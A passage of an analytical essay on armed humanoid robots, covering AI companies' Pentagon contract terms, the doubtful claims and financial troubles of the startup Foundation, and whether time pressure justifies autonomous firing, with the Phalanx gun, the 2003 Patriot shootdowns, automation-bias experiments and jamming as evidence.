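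Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He points out that it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, which is suggestive, but three cases are a small sample. Until a court intervenes, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

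### OpenAI's deal and its July principles

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. OpenAI also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

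OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is weaker than the company's red line. It allows all lawful purposes, and bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so that clause may forbid very little. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to policies as they stood when it was signed, but this protects only against the Pentagon loosening them later.

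OpenAI's better safeguard is technical. The company provides its models only over the cloud, with its own safety software running and cleared staff involved, and not on "edge devices", meaning computers inside the weapon. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is probably right for a robot in a basement with no signal. But a robot with a good connection could in principle send camera images to a distant model and receive a decision, and preventing this would depend on OpenAI's software and staff noticing it.

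Outsiders can't check much of this. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), an article in The Intercept, complained that the public would have to take the word of OpenAI and Hegseth.

In July OpenAI published a fuller set of principles for its Pentagon work. The company will not support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Instead, people must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. This requirement is very close to the Pentagon's own policy. The principles improve on simply promising to keep a human in the loop, because OpenAI says it will consider whether the person has enough time and understanding to exercise real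 judgment.

In February OpenAI ruled out directing autonomous weapons, while in July it ruled out doing so without appropriate human authorisation. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes February's restrictions as consistent with the new principles, but this overstates the similarity.

Duncan reports a wave of protests against this kind of work and a handful of resignations, including that of a leading robotics expert at OpenAI. Protesters left body bags outside the company's San Francisco office. Some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did a group of retired senior officers. The resignations show how strongly some insiders feel, but they are too few to show much about what most of the staff think.

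### Which armed robots each condition would allow

Suppose a Phantom used one of these models to interpret what its camera sees. The companies' published wording would give roughly these results:

| What the robot does | 2022 pledge | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries supplies, unarmed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Asks an operator before each shot | Refused | Allowed | Allowed, with extra scrutiny |
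| Chooses and shoots people while a supervisor can stop it | Refused | Unclear | Refused in February's red line, possibly allowed under July's principles |
| Chooses and shoots people with nobody able to stop it | Refused | Refused for now | Possibly allowed under July's principles, but not on board the robot under the current contract |

The third row is unclear for Anthropic because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and a supervisor with a stop button is not entirely out of the loop. But if Claude isn't reliable enough to choose whom to shoot, a supervisor who has half a second to object won't help much. His reasons therefore apply to more weapons than his definition covers, and a contract would need to state which standard applies.

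OpenAI's position depends largely on how much a commander can decide in advance. Its principles could count an order, valid for 20 minutes, to shoot anyone carrying a rifle in one building as enough human judgment, although its reviewers might refuse such a system because it would operate so close to the use of force. The principles could allow Pathak's robot on the same basis when it has less than a minute to save a life. Anthropic would refuse to supply that robot if nobody could intervene, at least until the technology improved.

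### Pathak's reply

Pathak's objection to "arbitrary lines" applies to all these conditions, as does his complaint that they leave the technology to China and Russia. He told the Post that the way to make the world safer is "by being strong".

The charge of arbitrariness is fair against parts of the 2022 pledge, which forbids a robot dog with a rifle, even under full human control, but not a drone with a missile. The people targeted would struggle to see why. The charge is less fair against Gariepy and Amodei, because their position depends on whether the machine works, and tests could show that they are wrong.

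Pathak is right that one company's refusal rarely stops a weapon. OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and Boston Dynamics' pledge never bound Ghost Robotics. If only the cautious companies withdraw, armies will buy from the others, and the robots may be worse. His claim that "no one else shares that" is not quite accurate, since Unitree, a Chinese company, signed the pledge, though its signature doesn't bind the Chinese army.

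Amodei agrees with Pathak about America's autocratic adversaries. He wrote that he believes in using AI to defeat them, and he offered to help make autonomous weapons reliable enough to use. But the two disagree about whether fielding the robot before that work is done makes an army stronger.

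## What the Phantom has done so far and the state of the company

Several reporters have seen the Phantom, so outsiders don't have to judge it by Pathak's forecasts alone. Public accounts describe it walking, handling toy blocks and slowly loading a mortar, but none describes it searching a building, armed or unarmed.

### The MK-1

The June 2026 report on Hiru News describes a BBC reporter's visit to Foundation's San Francisco workshop. The reporter found the Phantom MK-1, the first version of the robot, playing with children's coloured blocks, rather than the menacing robot soldier they had expected. Pathak explained that the company needed data on how the robot interacts with its surroundings. He pushed the 80 kg robot around the room to show that it could keep its balance.

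The MK-1 had no battery and no protection from dust or water, and it couldn't get up if it fell. Its hands were weak and clumsy, and it had no proper wrists. It can carry 44 pounds and walks at 1.7 metres per second, a brisk human pace, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. The article gives a price of about $150,000 to buy or $100,000 a year to lease, so the $100,000 that Politis quoted may have been the price of a year's lease.

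In March, TIME described the MK-1 as able to operate pistols, shotguns and M-16 rifles, according to *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with what the BBC saw. The robot can probably hold a gun and pull the trigger in a controlled test, but carrying one through a doorway and hitting the right person is much harder.

The mortar demonstration is less impressive than the May video suggested. During a visit in July, the MK-1 failed to finish loading the mortar in 15 minutes, according to Focal News. A human loader needs a few seconds. After watching a video of the demonstration, Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot startup, said, "You don't need a humanoid robot for that. You just make an auto turret."

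### The MK-2 and its software

Foundation launched the MK-2 in November. It weighs about 195 pounds and can carry 200, more than four times the MK-1's load, according to the company's 7 December press release. The company calls it the world's strongest humanoid for its size. It is protected from rain and dust, and Pathak says a simpler design has halved the cost of materials and parts, according to InternetUA.

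In June, Pathak had also promised about six hours of battery life and the ability to recover from a fall. The December press release mentions neither. Fall recovery matters more than the extra lifting power, because soldiers who had to pick up a fallen robot would face the danger it was meant to spare them.

The Phantom's control software, Cortex, combines two AI models. Pathak described them to the BBC, and for a job such as mapping the inside of a building they work roughly like this:

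1. An operator gives the robot a goal. It has to be a task for which Foundation has already trained the robot, through demonstrations using videos, images and text.
2. A "reasoning model", trained on examples of that task, interprets the goal and makes a plan, such as following the corridor and looking into each room.
3. A "world model" predicts how the surroundings will respond, for instance whether a door will swing open when the robot pushes it. This model learned from internet videos and from the robot's own experience, including the blocks.
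4. The robot acts, the cameras in its helmet show what happened, and the software adjusts its movements.

All of this concerns movement and handling objects, and predicting that a door will open is a different skill from recognising that a person is surrendering.

Foundation has also presented a new version, Cortex II, which learns by watching people. According to the company, 60 demonstrations can be enough to teach it a single operation. That would be useful in a factory, where a robot repeats the same operation all day, but less useful for searching buildings, because every search is different. It is unclear how much of Cortex II works yet. InternetUA reported that the company presented it together with the MK-2, but the company's press release says Cortex II "comes next" and calls it "the step that turns a strong machine into a capable worker". This description implies that the MK-2 is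 not yet a capable worker, and a soldier's job is harder than a factory worker's.

Robert Griffin, who develops humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told the BBC that a soldier can jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find the way through an unfamiliar house, but robots can't do this reliably. He warned that people see a human shape and assume human ability, although the machines "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". Walking and moving joints also drain batteries quickly. He thought six hours of operation would be "very impressive".

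Dean Fankhauser, whose firm Robozaps runs a marketplace for humanoids, was blunter, despite having a commercial reason to be optimistic. He told the BBC that today's commercial models can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, "let alone open a door". He thought it "fanciful" that China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan began now, but said this might change in five or ten years. Giuseppe Loianno, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told Focal News that the market's expectations were "a decade or even more" ahead of the technology.

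Pathak's schedule is much shorter. Earlier this year, Foundation was aiming for front-line deployment with the US military within 12 to 18 months, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Both timetables could be right if "deployment" meant carrying boxes near the front. Neither Fankhauser's evidence nor Loianno's gives much reason to expect a robot that can clear rooms by then.

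### What the Army's contest found

The US Army tested current humanoid robot technology in September 2026 in a competition called xTechHumanoid. It received 103 entries and chose ten finalists, who got $25,000 each, according to Terrill. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at the Marine base in Quantico on 9 and 10 September, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (2026).

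The Army had announced a series of tasks set within a small unit's combat mission. It was interested in basic abilities such as guarding a checkpoint, crossing gaps, clearing obstacles and fighting fires. Officials also looked at components such as thermal sensors and batteries.

Most of the winners had brought parts of a robot, or software for one:

- IHMC showed Alex, the most complete humanoid in the contest. It has joints built to survive impacts and some ballistic protection, and it mixes AI control with control by an operator.
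- ACES Group offered a system for storing energy.
- Hydroplane offered a compact power source that lasts a long time.
- RAS Labs made sensitive touch sensors for robot fingers.
- Velocity Explorations wrote software that turns an operator's commands into specific machine actions.

Two of the five winning entries concerned power, and the Army named power and endurance as a subject for further research. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the competition was a way to survey the industry quickly and learn which problems humanoids might solve. The Army did not conclude that it should buy humanoids for combat.

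Griffin, whose institute was among the winners, told Terrill that the individual requirements exceeded what any current robot can do. He said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep going for 24 hours. No soldier can either, so the robots' failure to meet that standard is weak evidence about whether they could be useful, and the long list of missing parts is better evidence.

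Foundation was not among the winners, but its MK-1 is related to Alex. According to CNBC's reporting, summarised in Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026), Foundation built the MK-1 on a robot also called Alex from Boardwalk Robotics, a Florida firm it bought in late 2024. Boardwalk was a spin-out of IHMC, so Griffin knows this line of robots unusually well, and his doubts carry some weight.

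Experts also disagree about whether the Army should want human-shaped robots. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS argued in The Next Web that stairwells, ladders and basements "were created for human movement", which could give humanoids an advantage in cities. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution replied that such robots are complex and expensive, while the war in Ukraine favors weapons that armies can adapt and build cheaply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace soldiers first. Fankhauser added that four-legged robots cross rough ground faster and more efficiently.

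Bondar's argument is the best one for the Phantom, but it depends on whether the robot can reliably climb stairs and open doors. Until it can, a cheap drone that flies in through a window will usually be more useful.

### The Ukraine tests

Foundation says it has already sent the Phantom to a war. TIME reported in March that two MK-1s went to Ukraine in February, initially to support reconnaissance at the front. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre, and Pathak told CNBC that the tests proved the robots could collect supplies on trips that now endanger soldiers.

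Accounts differ on whether the tests in Ukraine involved weapons. Pathak told the BBC in June that the Ukrainian military was testing two units and that weaponisation was part of the testing. InternetUA described the work as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, and Militarnyi described it as mainly logistics in hazardous areas. Even The Next Web, which accepted that the robots had gone to Ukraine, wrote that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict.

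Foundation may not have run any tests in Ukraine. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied Foundation's team, told Focal News that the group never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc then wrote in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

Focal News published LeBlanc's email on 14 November, 11 days before Pathak fired him, so their later quarrel doesn't explain it. Smith was with the team, and Brave1 was well placed to know about any official demonstration, whereas the accounts of successful tests seem to come mostly from the company.

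The reported lessons don't help much either. According to Militarnyi, the trials revealed a small payload, poor waterproofing, limited battery life and a tendency to lose balance or break down. Engineers could have found most of these problems by testing the robots in San Francisco. The robot the BBC saw had no battery, which would have made it poorly suited to reconnaissance, although the units meant for Ukraine may have had one.

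Unless a Ukrainian unit describes using a Phantom, it is safest to assume the robot has no battlefield record. Pathak's remark about weapons testing in Ukraine is even more doubtful. Foundation may have shown the robots to Ukrainians outside the country or sent them in on a later trip.

### The $24 million in contracts

Foundation's contracts with the US military have a similar problem. Two figures are in circulation:

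- **$24 million.** In April the Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo announced that Foundation had "just secured" a Pentagon contract of this size. The Next Web described the money as a group of research agreements with the Army, Navy and Air Force, for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling.
- **$3.22 million.** Focal News reported that federal spending records contain no $24 million contract with Foundation. Its subsidiary, Boardwalk, holds four contracts that add up to this smaller sum.

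CNBC's sources say Foundation inherited the contracts from Boardwalk. The Next Web had already reported this about some of them, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million. If CNBC's sources are right, describing the contracts as "just secured" was misleading, whatever the total.

The totals may differ because people counted different things. A contract's maximum value can be much larger than the amount the government has committed, and a company can count its share of a partner's work. Focal News points to a contract that IHMC, Boardwalk's research partner, won a year before the Fox Business announcement. If Foundation included that work in its total, that could explain much of the gap.

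All of this money is for research. The Next Web contrasts it with the $20 billion, ten-year Army contract that Anduril won in March. A production order would suggest that the military thinks humanoids work, whereas a research agreement shows only that someone there is interested in them.

Foundation also has a history of overstatement. In June 2024, CNBC reported that its fundraising materials claimed General Motors had promised to invest and had placed a $300 million order. GM denied both claims, and LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" that the materials existed. Given this history, Foundation should publish a list of its contracts if it wants outsiders to believe the larger figure.

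### Eric Trump's role

Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. He appeared with Pathak on Fox Business in April to promote the contracts. "We are America First," he said that month. "We have to win this race."

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". A Foundation spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser, and that he and the company both wanted to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Eric Trump's spokesperson told the Financial Times that he has "no involvement" in the company's management, operations, strategic decisions or government contract work.

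That description is strange for a chief strategy adviser, especially one who promotes the contracts on television. But the doubts about the $24 million also weaken Warren's charge. If Boardwalk already held the contracts when Foundation bought it in 2024, the Pentagon can't have awarded them as a favour to a man who became an adviser in 2026.

Future contracts are a more serious concern. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* reported that Foundation's leaders were in talks with administration officials about arming the robots. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Pathak said in April the company was talking to "almost all national security government bodies". These included the Department of Homeland Security, about patrols on the Mexican border. Warren's question will deserve a fuller answer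 if a large order follows for a robot that can't yet do the job.

### Production targets

Pathak's case for deterrence assumes robots in the hundreds of thousands. Foundation's stated targets have moved a good deal in about a year:

| When and where | Target |
|---|---|
| 2025, NewsNation | 10,000 robots in 2026 |
| 2026, The Next Web | 40 in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027 |
| June 2026, BBC report on Hiru News | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 |
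| December 2026, Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) | 5,000 in 2027 |

Going from 40 robots to 10,000 in a year is a 250-fold increase in output. For comparison, ARX Robotics, which makes much simpler ground vehicles, is working towards 1,800 a year at a new British plant.

There is no reliable public count of the Phantoms Foundation has built. In 2025 it planned 100 robots and ordered $2.2 million of components for them from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer. Foundation will almost certainly miss its 2026 target, because early production of the MK-2 is not due to begin until early 2027. "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year," Pathak told Semafor in April. He launched the new model in November, which left little time for validation.

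The Baro order also casts doubt on Pathak's statement to the BBC that a whole Phantom would eventually cost less than $20,000. If the components were for all 100 robots, they cost $22,000 per robot from one supplier alone. Mass production and the simpler MK-2 should bring costs down, but Foundation would first have to pay for a factory.

### Missed wages, the loan and the lawsuit

Foundation has recently struggled to pay its staff. At least two employees had already quit in 2025 over its turn to weapons, according to a former colleague who told Focal News that "nobody was comfortable with it".

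The company has raised roughly $21 million in total, according to The Next Web. CNBC reported that Pathak has been trying since at least January to raise hundreds of millions more at a valuation of $3 billion. In August, the company paid wages about two days late, after an existing investor provided an emergency loan. It then missed payroll on 30 October and had still not paid by 14 November.

Employees also lost their health insurance, as IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026) reported. *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) repeats details that CNBC obtained. Foundation told staff in a memo that their cover had ended retroactively in October. It blamed Rippling, the firm that administered the benefits, and offered to reimburse the cost of temporary cover. Rippling disputed that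 account. Foundation later paid a month of back wages but missed November's payroll for most workers, according to CNBC's December report.

Much of the anger concerns a $4.6 million loan from the company to Pathak. According to court documents, he authorised it in August 2025, when he was the only board member. CNBC first dated the loan to 2024, but the later date fits the property records better, because a company Pathak controls bought a house in Sausalito for $4.6 million in October 2025. The loan equals more than a fifth of the money Foundation has reportedly raised.

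Pathak has called it a short-term loan and told staff it has nothing to do with the cash shortage. He says he has put his own money into Foundation and draws only a nominal salary. Some outlets reported that existing investors knew about the loan, but LeBlanc alleges that the company did not disclose it to investors.

LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the money and asked the company's lawyer for the loan documents. Pathak fired him on 25 November. LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company in Los Angeles on 2 December, alleging wrongful termination, retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. In the complaint, he calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and accuses him of treating Foundation's money as his own. He also alleges that the company owes about $7 million to suppliers and other creditors. Baro Studio had already sued in August over $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs.

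The company accuses LeBlanc in turn. His termination letter cited "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but named no specific incident, according to Business Insider's account of the complaint, summarised in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026). LeBlanc denies the accusations. In its December press release, Foundation said it fired him for cause after an internal investigation into "documented conduct" and was confident in its defence. No court has ruled on either side's claims. Prosecutors have not charged Pathak over the collapse of Synapse, which he blames on its partner bank, Evolve.

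Repaying the loan would help with wages but wouldn't cover the $7 million LeBlanc says the company owes, let alone mass production. CNBC reported that Pathak is looking for another emergency loan and hopes Base Group, a Korean conglomerate linked to the Trumps, will invest $150 million. Arjun Sethi, the third co-founder, has left, but his firm is still one of the main investors.

Pathak was the only member of Foundation's board until Dmitriy Chebotarev, whose firm is the company's largest investor, and Richie Mathews joined him. Mathews will look for a permanent finance chief and more independent directors. Chebotarev said the board was "unified in support" of Pathak. In its press release, Foundation also introduced two advisers on defence strategy, but it described its unchanged mission as building "the best heavy industrial robots in the world" and did not mention soldiers.

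## Does speed require the machine to decide?

Pathak thinks that a robot with less than a minute to save a life should need less human approval. His argument is worth examining even if Foundation never builds a robot that can search a building, because another company might. Navies accepted a similar argument decades ago for shooting down missiles.

### The ship's gun that fires by itself

The usual precedent is the Close-In Weapon System (CIWS), a radar-guided gun that protects a warship from missiles that have got past its other defences. Duncan's article mentions it right after Pathak's example, and Horowitz complains there that many objections to autonomous weapons ignore what modern militaries already use. The ICRC's proposed treaty would keep such a gun legal, within limits, if it fired only at military objects.

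*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes how the American version, Phalanx, works in automatic mode:

1. The radar searches for approaching objects and detects one.
2. The radar tracks the object while the computer works out whether it is a threat.
3. If the computer classes it as a threat, the gun fires without waiting for anyone.
4. The system checks whether it has destroyed the target.

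An operator can override the gun or use its manual mode, in which the computer displays "recommend fire" and the operator fires. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that the Block 1B version also lets operators identify targets visually before engaging them. So a person can approve the shots when there is time.

A person usually doesn't have time to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile. According to the training text, less than a minute passes between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it, and the ship's decoys and longer-range weapons need part of that minute too. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about 1.5 seconds. If the ship's close-in gun can only hit it in the last two kilometres, the gun has about three seconds, and several missiles may arrive together. Kunstmann (2025) writes in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons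 Systems* that the Navy created the gun for responses "that exceed human reaction times".

Pathak's "less than a minute" happens to match the figure for a ship under attack. But the ship's gun fires by itself because it has only a few seconds of that minute, a limit that a robot with 50 seconds doesn't face.

The target matters as well as the time:

| | CIWS | Armed robot searching a building |
|---|---|---|
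| Surroundings | Usually open sea, with few civilians nearby | Rooms where families may be sheltering |
| What it must recognise | A fast object heading for the ship | A person whose behaviour may be ambiguous |
| What it protects | A ship and its crew | Soldiers or hostages, or sometimes only itself |
| What it destroys | Usually a missile | A human being |

Besides missiles, Phalanx can fire at low-flying aircraft, and its later versions can also fire at helicopters and small boats. Its success against missiles is weak evidence of how well it would tell a hostile helicopter from a friendly one.

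An anti-ship missile has to fly fast towards the ship, so it is hard to disguise. People are much less predictable. Griffin, the humanoid developer, told the BBC in the report on Hiru News that soldiers have easily fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, is a closer comparison. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews worked with many friendly aircraft overhead, and one crew had about as long to decide as Pathak's robot. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

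On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because a power fault had disabled its transponder without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

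The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. They had few ways to use that time, because nobody had loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

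The inquiry also blamed training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system, and the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

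Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of the error conflict. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives the official version, in which the crews of two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each crew's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

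John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a later study of the accidents, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18.

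Hawley's account explains more than the official summary, which didn't explain why the operators were fooled, but he published it 14 years after the event. The second look failed in both versions. The operators in the official account were checking one mistake against another, and in Hawley's the safeguard depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

Patriot also did its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that it engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it was defending and that none of them caused damage. But by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so that was roughly one error per 20,000 sorties, but nearly one in five engagements. The board judged that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks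 but not these conditions, and wanted operators to have more control.

A robot in a building could face worse odds. If it meets 100 civilians for every gunman, always recognises the gunman, and mistakes 1% of the civilians for fighters, about half the people it shoots will be civilians.

### When people defer to the machine

The crew that shot down the Tornado is a standard example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the evidence doesn't justify it. Hawley thinks better training helps but has limits, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

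Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a strong version of the effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers saw a series of eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

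When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in an online one (423 people). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. They could think for as long as they liked, so time pressure wasn't the cause. But the symbol had disappeared, so they couldn't settle the question by looking at the picture again.

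Trained people who can check the evidence do much better. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz (the former defence official mentioned earlier) and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in 7 or 10 seconds, and compared them with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

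The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to distrust a machine that is right. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the number of trials roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include trials in which people's first answer was already correct and they had nothing to change.

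*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) provides better evidence of aversion. It describes an experiment in which participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study. Real operators also sometimes distrust a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that the *Vincennes*' combat system had correctly identified the Iranian plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

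In Australian experiments, people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that the labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes.

People seem to defer to the machine most when they can't see for themselves. Patriot crews had only a symbol on a screen, and Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory. A robot's operator would at least have a camera picture, which might be clear in a lit corridor and nearly useless in a dark, smoky room. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that realistic conditions systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The Patriot errors support that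 worry, but "systematically" is too strong given the results from West Point and Shereshevsky's experiment.

Armies can reduce the problem by letting the operator judge the picture before seeing the software's label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest something similar. Judging the picture first would add a few seconds, so whether this is practical depends on how much time the operator has.

### What fits into a minute

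No published test has timed an operator approving shots for a humanoid, so this time budget combines a few known figures with guesses. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly a quarter of a second, so sending a picture and getting a command back takes about half a second, plus the time needed to process the video. The best available figures for recognition are the time limits from the West Point experiment, although it used aircraft silhouettes, which are only a rough substitute for a person in a back room.

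| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator and the command returns | 0.5 s | 2 s | Satellite delay; the slow figure is a guess |
| Operator turns from another robot's screen | 0 s | 20 s | Guess |
| Operator recognises what the camera shows | 7 s | 10 s | Time limits used by Kahn and colleagues |
| Operator studies a second view from another angle | 0 s | 10 s | The longer limit again |
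| Operator decides and presses the button | 1 s | 5 s | Guess |
| **Total** | **8.5 s** | **47 s** | |

Even the slow case fits into a minute, but only just. It wouldn't fit if the operator needed 40 seconds instead of 20 to work out what was happening on a neglected screen. Hawley's experience suggests that this step is the one to worry about, because operators who have been out of the loop are slow to catch up. The Tornado's loss also suggests that an operator who has time to press a button within a minute may still not have time to find out the truth.

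The budget gives different answers for different emergencies:

- A gunman is holding hostages and making demands. This may last for minutes or hours, so there is time for approval.
- A gunman is walking down a corridor towards a room where civilians are hiding, and will reach it in 30 seconds. An operator who is already watching can take a second look and still approve the shot in about 27 seconds. One who is busy with another robot probably can't.
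- Somebody runs at a squad from 30 metres away, holding an unclear object. At six metres a second they arrive in five seconds, which is too soon even for the quick case.
- A gunman behind a door raises his rifle at a soldier. The soldier has perhaps a second, and nobody can approve anything.

So Pathak's phrase covers some cases in which a person can decide and others in which nobody can. "Less than ten seconds" would describe his exception better.

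A faster decision doesn't always help, either. The robot's computer might classify the runner's object in a fraction of a second, but if the runner's hand is hiding it, the computer has no more information than a human would. The Patriot crew needed the Tornado to turn, and a faster computer wouldn't have made that happen any sooner.

The army also creates some of the time pressure itself. A missile has to be stopped before it hits, but a commander chooses how many robots to send in and how many people will watch them. Shereshevsky illustrates the general problem with a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If one officer has to review all 50 in an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than ten minutes for each. The army can relieve that kind of pressure by assigning more officers or carrying out fewer strikes.

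### When the link fails

Jamming removes the operator however much time there is. A jammer drowns out the radio signal, and thick walls can have the same effect.

In Ukraine, jamming has been a strong reason to give drones more autonomy. Many small drones need a pilot to steer them by video, and jamming near the target can make them miss. One remedy is software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone for the last stretch. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that autonomous drones able to track and attack enemies "without human interaction" have played a key role in Ukraine's strategy, but they don't distinguish drones that finish a pilot's attack from drones that choose their own targets. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, Russia's V2U drone chooses its own targets.

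Jamming is a better military argument for autonomy than reaction time. Training and extra staff can give operators more time to decide, but they can't restore a jammed link. If every robot stopped when it lost contact, an enemy could defend a building with a cheap jammer.

But a humanoid that loses its signal can stand still or walk back to the last place it had one, which a diving drone can't do. It could also trail an optical fibre, as some drones in Ukraine do to avoid jamming, though the fibre might snag on doors and corners. The software that finishes a drone pilot's attack after the link drops is also a poor model for searching a building. A drone takes a few seconds to reach a tank, which will almost certainly still be a valid target when it arrives. If a robot loses contact for a minute after its operator has approved shooting a gunman, he may have dropped his rifle by then, or a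 child may have walked in. Any approval that remains valid after the link is lost should therefore expire within seconds.

### Ways to keep a person involved

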